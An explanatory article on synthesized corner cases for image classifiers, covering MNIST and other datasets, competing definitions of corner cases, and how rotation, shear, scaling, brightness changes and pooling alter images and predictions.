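# Synthesized corner cases for image classifiers: what they are and how image transformations produce them

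## Image classifiers and the data they learn from

A synthesized corner case is an ordinary picture that a tester has rotated, sheared, scaled, brightened or otherwise transformed, and that a trained image classifier misclassifies although a person still recognises the object. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Engineers fit the program to a large collection of labelled pictures rather than writing its rules themselves, and much of its later behaviour depends on which pictures that collection holds.

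### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used to test classifiers since the 1990s. Each picture in it has 28 rows of 28 pixels, and each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, so one digit is a list of 784 numbers. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the web page where LeCun, Cortes and Burges published the collection, defines 0 as white background and 255 as black ink. A colour picture needs three such arrays, one each for red, green and blue.

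A classifier is a function from that list of numbers to a label with a score. For digits it first computes ten raw values, z₁ to z₁₀, one per class. A last step, the softmax, turns them into scores that are all positive and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest score, but that score is not the chance that the answer is right. For example, if the raw values for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the raw values keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top score to 0.87. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) attributes this inflation of the winning class's score to the exponential in the softmax. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, write that the score can be close to 1 without justification when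 an input is far from the training data.

Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of simpler functions called layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before and consists of many units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit's output for a given image is called its activation.

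LeNet is a good example of a convolutional neural network (CNN), a network that slides filters across an image, because it is small and appears in many of the experiments on rotated digits. Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed it to read handwriting. *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a version whose first layer slides 20 filters of 5 by 5 pixels across the image. Each filter produces a map of activations, which are high where the patch of image matches the filter's weights and low elsewhere. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block of the map. The second layer repeats both steps with 50 filters. It is followed by a layer of 500 units, each connected to everything in the layer before, and then by ten outputs.

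### Training and testing

Training sets the weights. The program starts with random weights, runs a labelled image through the network, and uses a loss function to measure how far the scores are from the right answer. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the correct class, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many times. MNIST supplies 60,000 training images, roughly 6,000 per digit.

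A large network can fit its training images and still do poorly on new ones, so developers keep back a test set and count how many of its images the trained network labels correctly. MNIST's test set has 10,000 images, and LeCun and colleagues made sure that no one's handwriting appears in both the training set and the test set. Scores on this test have long been high. The simple CNN in *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) got 99.22%, or 78 mistakes. Mistakes on ordinary MNIST digits are often between digits that look alike. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025), for example, lists 54 eights that a network labeled as nines.

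### What a distribution is, and what lies outside it

The distribution of image data describes how often the process that produces the images yields each possible image, including those it yields rarely or never. *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software* (2019) treats MNIST's training and test sets as following the same distribution because both are drawn at random from one pool. The standard assumption behind a test set is that it follows the same distribution as the training set.

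People wrote the MNIST digits on forms, which were scanned in pure black and white. LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which produced some grey at the edges of the strokes, and then placed its centre of mass in the middle of a 28 by 28 field. The resulting digits are centred, evenly dark and upright, apart from the slant of the handwriting, on a blank background. This process never produces a 4 in the bottom corner or a 7 half in shadow. Such images are out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike what the process behind the training data would produce. The boundary is gradual. A ten-degree lean is ordinary in handwriting and a forty-degree lean is at best very rare, but no particular angle separates the two.

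This limits what a test score can measure. Accuracy is an average over the distribution, so images that the process never produces do not count toward it. A classifier could get every such image wrong and still score 99.22%. Adding more test images from the same pool would not help. With 10,000 images, the sampling error on that score is only about 0.09 percentage points. A test set ten times as large would reduce the error to about 0.03 points but would still contain no 4 in the corner.

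The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected the digits in MNIST in two batches, intending one for training and the other for testing. Census Bureau employees wrote the training batch and high-school students wrote the test batch, and the employees' digits were much cleaner. Recognition systems with error rates under 1% on the employees' digits had error rates of around 10% on the students'. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two batches so that conclusions would not depend on which one was used for training. This was sensible for a benchmark, but it means that the score no longer shows the gap between the two groups of writers.

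Researchers can also measure the gap directly by altering the test images and running the test again. When Mu and Gilmer rotated their test images, accuracy fell from 99.22% to 93.73%. When they shifted the digits away from the centre, it fell to 56.33%. They reported that most of the network's errors were on images a person would find easy. However, they had tuned the strength of each change to hurt the models while leaving the digit legible, so these numbers do not estimate how often a classifier would fail in use. The weakness persists in newer networks. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how classifiers handle uncertainty, Manchingal (2025) tested a standard CNN that scored about 99% on ordinary MNIST but 80.80% on digits rotated by a random angle between 0 and 60 degrees.

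### Five datasets

Most of the experiments on transformed images use one of these collections.

- MNIST: 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): some 630,000 digits from photographs of house numbers, with the uneven light and clutter of a real street.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them cats, frogs, ships and trucks, with 6,000 images per class.
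- ImageNet: more than 14 million photographs with labels that people assigned, in over 20,000 categories. Its yearly contest, and most research since, uses a list of 1,000 classes.
- GTSRB (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark): photographs of German road signs, which a classifier has to sort by type of sign.

Training datasets differ in how much variation they contain. Lighting hardly varies across MNIST digits, whereas a road sign in GTSRB may be in sun or shade. The same change in brightness can therefore take an image well outside the distribution of one dataset but leave it within that of another.

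### Data augmentation

Developers can use data augmentation to widen the training distribution without collecting new images. They make altered copies of the training images, give each copy the label of its original, and train on the originals and copies together. The technique was already in use when MNIST was introduced. LeCun and colleagues list networks trained on random combinations of shifts, scaling, skewing and compression, including a LeNet whose test error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. *SampleAhead* (2018) gives a typical recipe for digits, in which each copy undergoes one of seven changes, such as a rotation by a random angle of up to 15 degrees either way, or a horizontal or vertical scaling, shift or shear. The copies cover only the range of changes the developer chose, so a digit rotated by 40 degrees is still unlike anything in this recipe's training set. The developer must also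 be right that each change preserves the label. Mirroring a truck does, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and if the copy keeps the label 6, the network is trained on a false label.

### Adversarial perturbations and the size of a change

There is another well-known way to make a classifier fail, and it does not involve turning or brightening anything. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixel values that somebody computes in order to make a particular model err, usually while keeping it too small for people to notice. The computation borrows the machinery of training. Training asks how the loss changes with the weights and moves the weights to lower it; the attacker asks how the loss changes with the pixels and moves the pixels to raise it. In the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes

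x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and ε a small number. Every pixel goes up or down by ε (or stays put where its gradient is zero), whichever way makes the loss grow.

Researchers measure the size of such a change with Lp norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and an attacker alters them to 103, 146, 200 and 50. The changes are 3, −4, 0 and 0, so the L-infinity norm is 4 and the L2 norm is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. An attacker typically fixes a limit ε and considers only images within that distance of the original, a region called a norm ball. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small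 gradient steps and, after each one, moves the image back into the ball if it has left.

Very small changes to an image can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. In Manchingal's experiments, the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.005 reduced a standard CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.08% to 41.54%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such work, this ε limits the change in each value to little more than one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

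### One digit, turned

Anyone can rotate a digit in an image editor, without gradients or access to the classifier's weights. The usual example is the digit 1. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* shows a LeNet that labels a 1 correctly at small angles but labels it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees, with a high score for the wrong answer. *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a slight rotation lowers LeNet's top score for a 1 from 99% to 74%, and that at 90 degrees the network labels it a 7 with a score of 99%. A 1 rotated by 90 degrees is a horizontal stroke, and a person who had not watched it turn might not call it a 1 either, so errors at the largest angles are weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

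In 2015, Gal and Ghahramani published an example of how rotating an image can make a classifier mislabel it. They trained LeNet on the full MNIST training set, picked an image of a 1, and rotated it a little further each time until they had twelve pictures. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5, and the last five as 7.

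## What counts as a corner case

The network misclassified seven of Gal and Ghahramani's twelve pictures. Whether any of the seven is a corner case depends on the definition, and researchers use at least five. Some definitions concern only the conditions in which a system operates, and others only its mistakes.

### The engineering sense

Engineers used the term "corner case" before anyone applied it to neural networks. Suppose a component has to work between 0 and 70 degrees Celsius and between 4.5 and 5.5 volts. The permitted settings form a rectangle. A test at 70 degrees and 5 volts is on an edge, and a test at 70 degrees and 4.5 volts is at a corner. With n parameters there are 2ⁿ corners, so ten parameters give 1,024. Few users run a device at several of its limits at once, so faults that appear only there can easily go unnoticed.

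People who test automated vehicles use the term more loosely. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines a corner case as a combination of normal operating parameters, such as an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Each of these conditions is expected in normal operation, but the combination may be rare.

In January 2020, BSI, the British standards body, defined a corner case as a combination of parameter values that were each within a system's capabilities but together formed a rare condition that challenged it. By October, BSI's *Corner case* (2020) no longer mentioned difficulty and covered any "rare but plausible combination" of two or more independent parameter values. A tester can therefore decide whether a situation fits the October definition without running the system. BSI's *Edge case* (2022)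 reserves "edge case" for a single rare but plausible value.

### How the term moved to learned models

An image classifier's inputs are pixel values rather than a short list of parameters with permitted ranges. The corners of the space of MNIST images are the images in which every pixel is either pure black or pure white. Many of these are legible digits, so for images, being at a geometric corner has little to do with being difficult to classify.

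In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied the term to neural networks by comparing them with ordinary programs. Their example program has a bug that appears only when the input is the number 0xdeadbeef. A tester who draws 32-bit numbers at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting it on each draw. For a network, they imagine a picture that activates the units for "nose" and "red" together, as a photograph of a clown might. Random test pictures seldom contain clowns, so a network that labels the clown a car could pass its tests. They also cite two real crashes, one in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky, and one in which a Google car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that it would yield. According to Pei and colleagues, neither company had such a case in its test set.

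All of these examples fit the engineering sense, but Pei and colleagues' program searches for inputs on which networks go wrong and does not measure how rare those inputs are. It found, for example, a slightly darker version of a road scene on which a driving network steers right, into the guardrail, instead of left. Only the brightness differs, so this is not a combination of rare values and BSI's definition does not cover it. Koopman and colleagues would call it an edge case, because they use that term for conditions, such as a light haze, that look unremarkable to a person but trigger a fault.

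Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built a similar tool called DeepTest for driving networks, describe erroneous corner-case behaviours as the counterpart of logic bugs in ordinary software. They also write that crashes often happen in rare, previously unseen corner cases. They therefore use the term both for the mistakes and for the conditions that cause them. Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Validation*, focus more narrowly on error-inducing inputs that a system meets in operation. Under that usage, a misclassified picture in a test set is not yet a corner case.

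In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a 2021 survey of practical methods for AI safety, Pohl, Hoffmann and colleagues noted that some work uses the term for any erroneous behaviour and some uses it for rare combinations of input values. They adopted the first usage and doubted that a corner case has to be rare. The two groups of work overlap more than this suggests. *A machine learning environment for evaluating autonomous driving software* (2020), one of the papers they cite for the second usage, describes a detector for use with a driving simulator. In practice, the detector tests for errors, because it compares the true state of the simulated world with the AI driver's estimate and saves any situation in which they differ, such as an estimate of "safe to drive" after a collision.

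### Misclassified, or close to a class boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class, and an image near the boundary between two regions needs only a small push to change its label. Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, include such images in their definition. Their set of corner cases is

{ x | DL(x + perturbation) ≠ label(x) }, where 0 < |perturbation| ≤ ε

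DL gives the class that the network outputs, label(x) is the true label, and ε is a small constant. The paper's diagram shows two kinds of image in this set: those the network already misclassifies and those it only narrowly classifies correctly. Suppose an image of a 4 gets a raw value of 3.1 for class 4 and 3.0 for class 9. The network is right, but a pixel change that raises the class 9 value by 0.2 and leaves the class 4 value the same would make it wrong. The image is a corner case if a change within ε can do that.

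The number of images that count as corner cases depends heavily on ε. If ε is 0.005 in the L-infinity norm, as in Manchingal's attack on a CIFAR-10 network, at least 58% of the test images are corner cases for that network. Most of them would be ordinary photographs that the network classifies correctly.

Ouyang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by counting only images the network misclassifies. Their network scored 99.17% on the MNIST test set, which leaves 83 corner cases, all of them untransformed test digits. They also ranked the test digits by how much the network's activations differed from those on training images. Near the top were digits with thick strokes, a strong slant or unusual shapes, and people could not read some of them either. The formula does not exclude illegible digits, as long as the dataset labels them.

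*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks developers to document their search for two kinds of difficult input. The first is data from class boundaries. The second is data that the system is meant to process correctly but that is so rare that a random sample is unlikely to contain any.

### Levels of corner case in automated driving

Researchers on automated driving have mostly sorted corner cases by what is unusual in the scene. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) orders five levels of corner cases, from pixels up to scenarios, by how hard they should be to detect.

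- Pixel level: dead pixels, or a camera image overexposed by the sun at the end of a tunnel.
- Domain level: a change of weather, place or time of day.
- Object level: something unfamiliar, such as a lion on the street.
- Scene level: familiar things in an unusual place or number, such as a fallen tree on the road or a demonstration.
- Scenario level: a sequence of events, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer.

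A single transformed photograph can belong only to the lower levels. Strong brightening produces something like the overexposed tunnel exit, but a scenario needs a series of images. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) observes that no universally accepted definition exists and proposes one that also needs a series. It defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that the driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that appears in the sky may be unpredictable, but it seldom matters to the driver. The paper's detector predicts the next video frame and compares it with the real one, so it cannot be used on a single image of a digit.

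*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker and colleagues, 2021) grouped such levels into layers. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) summarises the scheme. It has layers for the sensor, the content of the scene and how the scene changes over time, as well as a "method layer" for cases in which a model reaches its limits, for example because its training data were incomplete. A misread rotated digit fits the method layer best, since nothing is wrong with the sensor or the object.

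Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that levels built on examples ignore what a particular model has learned from. One earlier scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, they write, yet the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sell for use under limited conditions operate only in traffic jams. They replace the levels with a condition on the training data. A new observation x with label y is a corner case if and only if

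P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish semantic corner cases, in which a new kind of object appears in an otherwise familiar picture, from covariate ones, in which the whole picture looks different but the label is a familiar one. A rotated or brightened digit is of the covariate kind. The definition makes no reference to the model's answer, so a picture taken in fog is a corner case for a network trained only in clear weather even if the network gets everything in it right.

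### A working definition

For transformed images, it is useful to combine the condition on errors with the condition on the training data, and to add a condition on what people see. Let f be a trained classifier, x a seed image with the correct label y, and T a transformation with a parameter θ, such as an angle. The image T(x, θ) is a synthesized corner case for f if:

1. f(x) = y, so the classifier gets the seed right;
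2. f(T(x, θ)) ≠ y, so it gets the transformed image wrong;
3. people still give T(x, θ) the label y;
4. T(x, θ) is unlike the data on which f was trained, including any augmented copies.

The first condition links the error to the transformation. Mu and Gilmer's network misclassified 627 of the rotated test digits. Up to 78 of those errors may come from seeds that it also misclassified before rotation, so at least 549 meet the first two conditions.

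The third condition is a matter of degree, since people can disagree about a badly distorted digit. A tester has to decide what share of people must give the label y. Experimenters often skip this step and assume that the label stays the same if the transformation's parameters are kept within a small enough range.

Unlike BSI's definition, this one does not require the image to be plausible. A 7 rotated by 90 degrees can meet all four conditions even if the classifier never receives such an image in use. The definition also does not depend on the classifier's confidence, so a wrong answer at 51% counts as much as one at 99%.

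### Four digits under each definition

Suppose a tester shows four images to a network trained on upright MNIST digits without augmentation. The first two are a 4 and a 7 that the tester has rotated by 40 degrees. The network still reads the 4 correctly but reads the 7 as a 2. The third is an ordinary upright 8, which the network reads as a 9. The fourth is a 6 that the tester has turned upside down, which the network also reads as a 9. A program that transforms images automatically would label this last image 6, copying the label from the seed image.

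| Definition | Turned 4, read as 4 | Turned 7, read as 2 | Upright 8, read as 9 | Upside-down 6, read as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination of conditions | No | No | No | No |
| Any error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the label stays 6 |
| Misclassified or near a boundary | Only if near a boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the label stays 6 |
| Error met in operation | No | Only if it turns up in use | Only if it turns up in use | No |
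| Near-zero probability in the training data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the label stays 6 |
| Working definition | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the four is a corner case in the engineering sense, because the tester changed only one condition in each. A digit that was tilted, dim and off-centre might qualify.

The turned 4 is a corner case under Schmidt and colleagues' definition because it is unlike the training data. The other definitions exclude it, unless it lies near a decision boundary, because the network classifies it correctly. The upright 8 is the reverse case, a misclassified image of a familiar kind. A tester who counts every error as a corner case can collect dozens of these from the MNIST test set without transforming any images.

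The upside-down 6 is a problem for every definition that relies on the recorded label. A person would call it a 9, as the network does, so the label is wrong. Correcting the label changes whether the image counts as a corner case under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, because the training data contain many similar shapes labeled 9 and almost none labeled 6. In operation, such an image has no copied label, and the system receives a 9 and classifies it correctly.

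### What "never appears in the training data" can mean

Descriptions of corner cases often include the phrase "never appears in the training data", which has to mean that the training data contain no images of that kind. Taken literally, the phrase would cover almost every possible image, since there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST images and the training set contains only 60,000. Nearly every test image is also absent from the training set, yet Mu and Gilmer's network classified more than 99% of test images correctly, so exact absence cannot be what makes an image difficult.

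The same difficulty affects the formula P(x, y) ≈ 0. Schmidt and colleagues call P an empirical distribution, and a distribution made up only of training examples gives every new image a probability of zero. To detect corner cases, they have to spread the probability out. They do this using the network's internal representations of images. One method measures how far a new image is from its nearest training images, and another fits a set of bell-shaped curves to the training data. Both depend on the chosen distance measure and cut-off.

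Suppose every 7 in a training set leans somewhere between 20 degrees to the left and 20 degrees to the right. A new 7 that leans by 12.34 degrees may match none of them exactly, but hundreds are within a degree of it. A 7 that leans by 40 degrees is at least 20 degrees from all of them, so only its absence from the training set could matter.

The fourth condition concerns the transformed image T(x, θ) and not the parameter θ, because θ measures only how much the tester changed the image. A rotation beyond some angle does not always put an image outside the training data. If a handwritten 1 leans 20 degrees to the right, rotating it 20 degrees to the left makes it upright and more typical than before. Brightening an underexposed photograph can have the same effect.

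Whether an input is of a new kind also depends on how narrowly the tester defines "kind". Suppose a developer augments the training set with rotated 1s but not rotated 7s. A rotated 7 is then new if the kind is "rotated 7s" but not if it is "rotated digits", so the report of the experiment should state the definition. A tester who does not know what the training set contained cannot check whether an input is of a new kind.

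### A corner case belongs to a model and its data

Whether an image is a corner case depends on the network. A rotated 7 may be a corner case for a network trained on upright digits but not for one trained with rotations of up to 45 degrees. Two networks trained on the same data can also have different corner cases. Pohl and colleagues note that some corner cases are specific to the type or layout of the network, which makes it harder to apply findings from one system to another. Images published as corner cases for one network are therefore only possible corner cases for another.

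An image can stop being a corner case when the model is retrained. Tian and colleagues propose adding error-causing images to the training data. For Schmidt and colleagues, a kind of weather is no longer a corner case once the training set includes it, even if the model still makes errors in it. If "corner case" means any error, an image stops being one only when the model gets it right. Under the working definition, an image stops being a corner case if the training data includes its kind or if the model gets it right. If the network has trained on many 7s turned by 40 degrees and still misreads one, that is an ordinary error on familiar data.

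Removing known cases may do little for overall safety. Koopman and colleagues warn that if rare faults are practically endless, fixing even many of them hardly reduces the number left. They also point out that a system that passes a set of tests after debugging is free only of the bugs those tests can find. A network retrained on a tester's rotated digits should therefore at least be tested on rotated digits it has not trained on and on other transformations.

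### Synthesized and real-world cases

Synthesized and real-world corner cases differ in how the images were produced, not necessarily in their pixels. For example, a tester can darken a photograph of a road sign until it looks just like another photograph taken at dusk. If a classifier misclassifies both, and both are unlike its training data, the darkened photograph is a synthesized corner case, and the dusk photograph is a real-world one if it arose in ordinary use.

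Whether an image is synthesized does not depend on how realistic it looks. Tian and colleagues chose transformations that imitate rain, fog and camera movement because developers may have little use for errors on images that are unlikely to occur, but the resulting images are still synthesized. A broken camera, on the other hand, can produce a real image that looks like a clumsy edit.

Some images are neither made by transforming a digital image nor taken of a situation that arose by itself, such as a photograph of a physical sign that a tester has tilted. Koopman and colleagues count events that testers stage on a road or a closed course as a form of simulation.

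A tester knows more about a synthesized image than about a real-world one. A synthesized case comes with a seed, a label and an exact parameter value, so the tester can undo the change and see whether the error disappears. A real-world case usually has no seed, so the first condition of the working definition cannot apply to it, and somebody has to look at the picture to label it. But a record of real-world cases can show how often they occur in use, whereas the frequency of synthesized cases depends on which angles and brightness levels the tester chose.

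## How rotation, shear, scale and brightness change an image and a prediction

The working definition leaves the transformation T unspecified, but in practice testers choose from a short list. Rotation, shear, scaling and translation move the content of an image, while brightness and contrast changes leave the content in place and alter the pixel values. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Models of Computational Profiles*, but they write that transformations of position only "somehow" maintain the intensity of the pixels. This qualification is justified because a rotated image usually contains many pixel values that its seed image did not.

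### The formulas for position

Rotation, shear, scaling and translation are all affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. An affine transformation moves the point (x, y) to

x′ = m₁x + m₂y + m₃

y′ = m₄x + m₅y + m₆

Engineers usually write the six numbers as a matrix with two rows and three columns. Tian and colleagues give the matrices for their driving tests, shown here with a semicolon between the rows.

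| Transformation | New position of (x, y) | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by (tₓ, t_y) | (x + tₓ, y + t_y) | [1, 0, tₓ; 0, 1, t_y] |
| Scaling by sₓ and s_y | (sₓx, s_y y) | [sₓ, 0, 0; 0, s_y, 0] |
| Shear by kₓ and k_y | (x + kₓy, y + k_y x) | [1, kₓ, 0; k_y, 1, 0] |
| Rotation by angle q | (x cos q − y sin q, x sin q + y cos q) | [cos q, −sin q, 0; sin q, cos q, 0] |

Tian and colleagues rotated road scenes by 3 to 30 degrees, sheared them by factors from −0.1 to −1.0 and enlarged them 1.5 to 6 times. At the extremes, a shear of −1.0 tilts a vertical lamp post by 45 degrees, and a sixfold enlargement leaves only one thirty-sixth of the scene in view if the frame stays the same size.

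All the matrices except translation leave the point (0, 0) where it is. In an image array, this point is usually the top left corner. If a tester applies the rotation matrix to a 28 by 28 digit without moving the origin, the digit rotates around that corner, and at 30 degrees its centre moves by almost 10 pixels. Testers usually prevent this by shifting the centre of the image to the origin, rotating, and shifting back.

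Rotating an image by 30 degrees moves a pixel at (10, 0), 10 pixels to the right of the centre, to (10 cos 30°, 10 sin 30°), or about (8.66, 5). Here y increases upwards. Most image software numbers rows downwards, so the same matrix turns the picture clockwise. A rotation by angle q moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r·sin(q/2), which is about 5.2 pixels for this point and zero for a point at the centre.

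### From positions back to pixels

There is no pixel at (8.66, 5). A program could round to the nearest pixel and copy the value there, but this leaves gaps. If the scale factor is 2, for example, only one pixel in four of the enlarged image receives a value. OpenCV, a widely used library of image-processing functions, therefore works backwards. It goes through the pixels of the new image and computes where each one's "donor" lies in the source:

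dst(x, y) = src(fₓ(x, y), f_y(x, y))

Here fₓ and f_y are the inverse of the transformation the tester asked for.

In the example, the new pixel closest to (8.66, 5) is (9, 5). Rotating it back by 30 degrees gives (10.29, −0.17), which lies between four source pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four, giving closer ones more weight. The source pixel at (10, 0) gets a weight of 0.706 × 0.830 = 0.586. If that pixel has the value 200 and the other three are 0, the new pixel has the value 117, and the rest of the brightness goes to neighbouring pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation would copy the 200 unchanged, but it makes smooth strokes ragged. OpenCV also offers cubic and Lanczos interpolation, which use more source pixels.

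Bilinear interpolation blurs the image, and this affects thin strokes most. Rotating a square image by 90 degrees about its centre causes no blur, because every pixel lands exactly on a pixel position.

Shrinking an image can create false patterns. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 200, and the program halves its length by keeping every second pixel. The result is all 0 or all 200, depending on which pixel the program starts with. Averaging each pair first gives a row of 100s, which loses the stripes but keeps the average brightness.

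Rotating a square image about its centre leaves part of the frame without source pixels, about 7% of it at 10 degrees, 15% at 30 degrees and 17% at 45 degrees. An equal share of the original image is cut off. The program can fill the empty corners with a constant, usually black, or it can repeat or mirror the pixels at the edge. Filling with 0 is harmless on MNIST because the background is already 0. On a photograph it adds four black triangles, and any error might then be due to the triangles rather than the rotation.

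The fill complicates any experiment of this kind. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, placed shrunken photographs in a larger frame and tested them with a black surround, then with a surround that a simple program filled in from nearby pixels. Starting with a larger picture and cutting out the middle avoids the need for filler. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, move a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel photograph, so whatever enters at the edge is part of the original photograph. A 30-degree rotation needs a source about 1.37 times as wide as the window.

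### The formulas for brightness

Brightness and contrast changes replace each pixel value p with

p′ = a·p + b

OpenCV calls a the gain, which controls contrast, and b the bias, which controls brightness. The sample code in OpenCV's *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!* also clips the result, setting values above 255 to 255 and values below 0 to 0.

With a gain of 1.2 and a shift of 30, a pixel value of 200 becomes 270, which the program clips to 255. Every pixel that started at 188 or more also becomes 255, so 68 different shades turn into the same white and any detail in a bright sky disappears. Lowering the contrast also loses information, though less visibly. A gain of 0.5 reduces the 256 shades to about half as many, because pixel values have to be whole numbers.

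Tian and colleagues used shifts of up to 100 and gains of up to 3.0. A shift of 100 clips any pixel that starts above 155, and a gain of 3.0 clips any pixel that starts above 85. In *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, Gao and Han (2019) instead reject any test image with values outside the range from 0 to 255, so they cannot brighten a photograph that has even one pure white pixel.

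The word "brightness" can be misleading for MNIST, where high pixel values represent ink. Adding 30 to every pixel turns the paper grey but leaves the darkest ink unchanged, so the digit has less contrast with its background.

The complement, 255 − p, fits the same formula with a = −1 and b = 255, although OpenCV's definition requires a positive gain. It turns black ink on white paper into white ink on black paper, which no ordinary change in lighting does. No pixel values clip, and applying the complement again restores the original exactly.

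Tian and colleagues also blur images by replacing each pixel with a combination of the pixels in its neighbourhood, and they build fog and rain effects from several filters of this type.

### Combining transformations

Affine transformations combine by matrix multiplication, and the order affects the result. If a tester shifts a centred digit 10 pixels to the right and then rotates the image anticlockwise about its centre, the digit also moves upwards, but if the tester rotates first, the digit only moves sideways.

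A program that combines several transformations loses less detail if it multiplies their matrices first and interpolates once, because the losses add up when it interpolates after each step. For example, shifting a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 200, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right with bilinear interpolation gives 0, 0, 100, 100, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 50, 100, 50, whereas a single shift by a whole pixel would have given 0, 0, 0, 200, 0. After the two half-pixel shifts, the stroke is centered on the correct pixel, but its peak value is halved and it is three pixels wide instead of one.

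A later step cannot undo clipping. If a tester adds 100 to every pixel and then subtracts 100, a pixel that started at 255 stays at 255 after the addition and ends at 155. Clipping also makes the order matter when a tester combines a brightness change with a rotation, shear or scaling that interpolates between pixels. Interpolating halfway between pixels of 100 and 250 gives 175, and adding 30 afterwards gives 205. Adding 30 first clips the brighter pixel to 255, and interpolation then gives 192.5.

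Tian and colleagues' search program applies two transformations to an image and, if the result activates new units in the network, transforms that result again. After a few rounds, an image has therefore been interpolated several times and possibly clipped several times.

Combining transformations can also distort an image more than a tester has checked, even when each one stays within its own limit. Merlo and colleagues find such limits by trying parameter values, inspecting the results and narrowing the range until the images keep their meaning. Suppose this procedure allows rotations of up to 15 degrees and shears of up to 0.3. A shear of 0.3 tilts a vertical stroke by 16.7 degrees, so together the two can tilt it by almost 32 degrees, which is more than the tester saw when checking each transformation separately.

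### Why a shift can change the prediction

Translation is the simplest transformation to analyse, and convolutional networks were meant to cope with it. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so when an object moves three pixels to the right, its pattern in the activation map should move three pixels to the right as well. The term for this property is shift-equivariance:

F(shift(X)) = shift(F(X))

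A classifier should be shift-invariant, F(shift(X)) = F(X), because shifting an image should not change its label. If shifting the image only shifts its activation maps, the classifier can achieve this by summing each map over all positions, since the order of the terms does not affect the sum. Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed a forerunner of today's convolutional networks around 1980, expected its output not to depend on an object's position or on slight changes in its shape or size.

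Azulay and Weiss explain that this reasoning overlooks subsampling. Most networks repeatedly shrink their activation maps to save computation, either by pooling or by moving the filter several pixels at a time, and shrinking has the same problem here as in an ordinary image. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example. Take the row

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

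and keep the larger value in each pair, as LeNet's pooling step does along both directions of an image. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1. Now move the row one place, with the last value wrapping round to the front. The pairs become (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. A shift by one pixel has doubled the total activation.

Zhang splits pooling into two steps to find the cause. The first step takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs. This gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, a longer row that moves when the input moves. The second step discards every second value, and the output then no longer just moves with the input. The sampling theorem states that samples preserve a signal only if they come at least twice as often as its fastest variation. Below that rate, fast variation appears as slow variation, an effect called aliasing.

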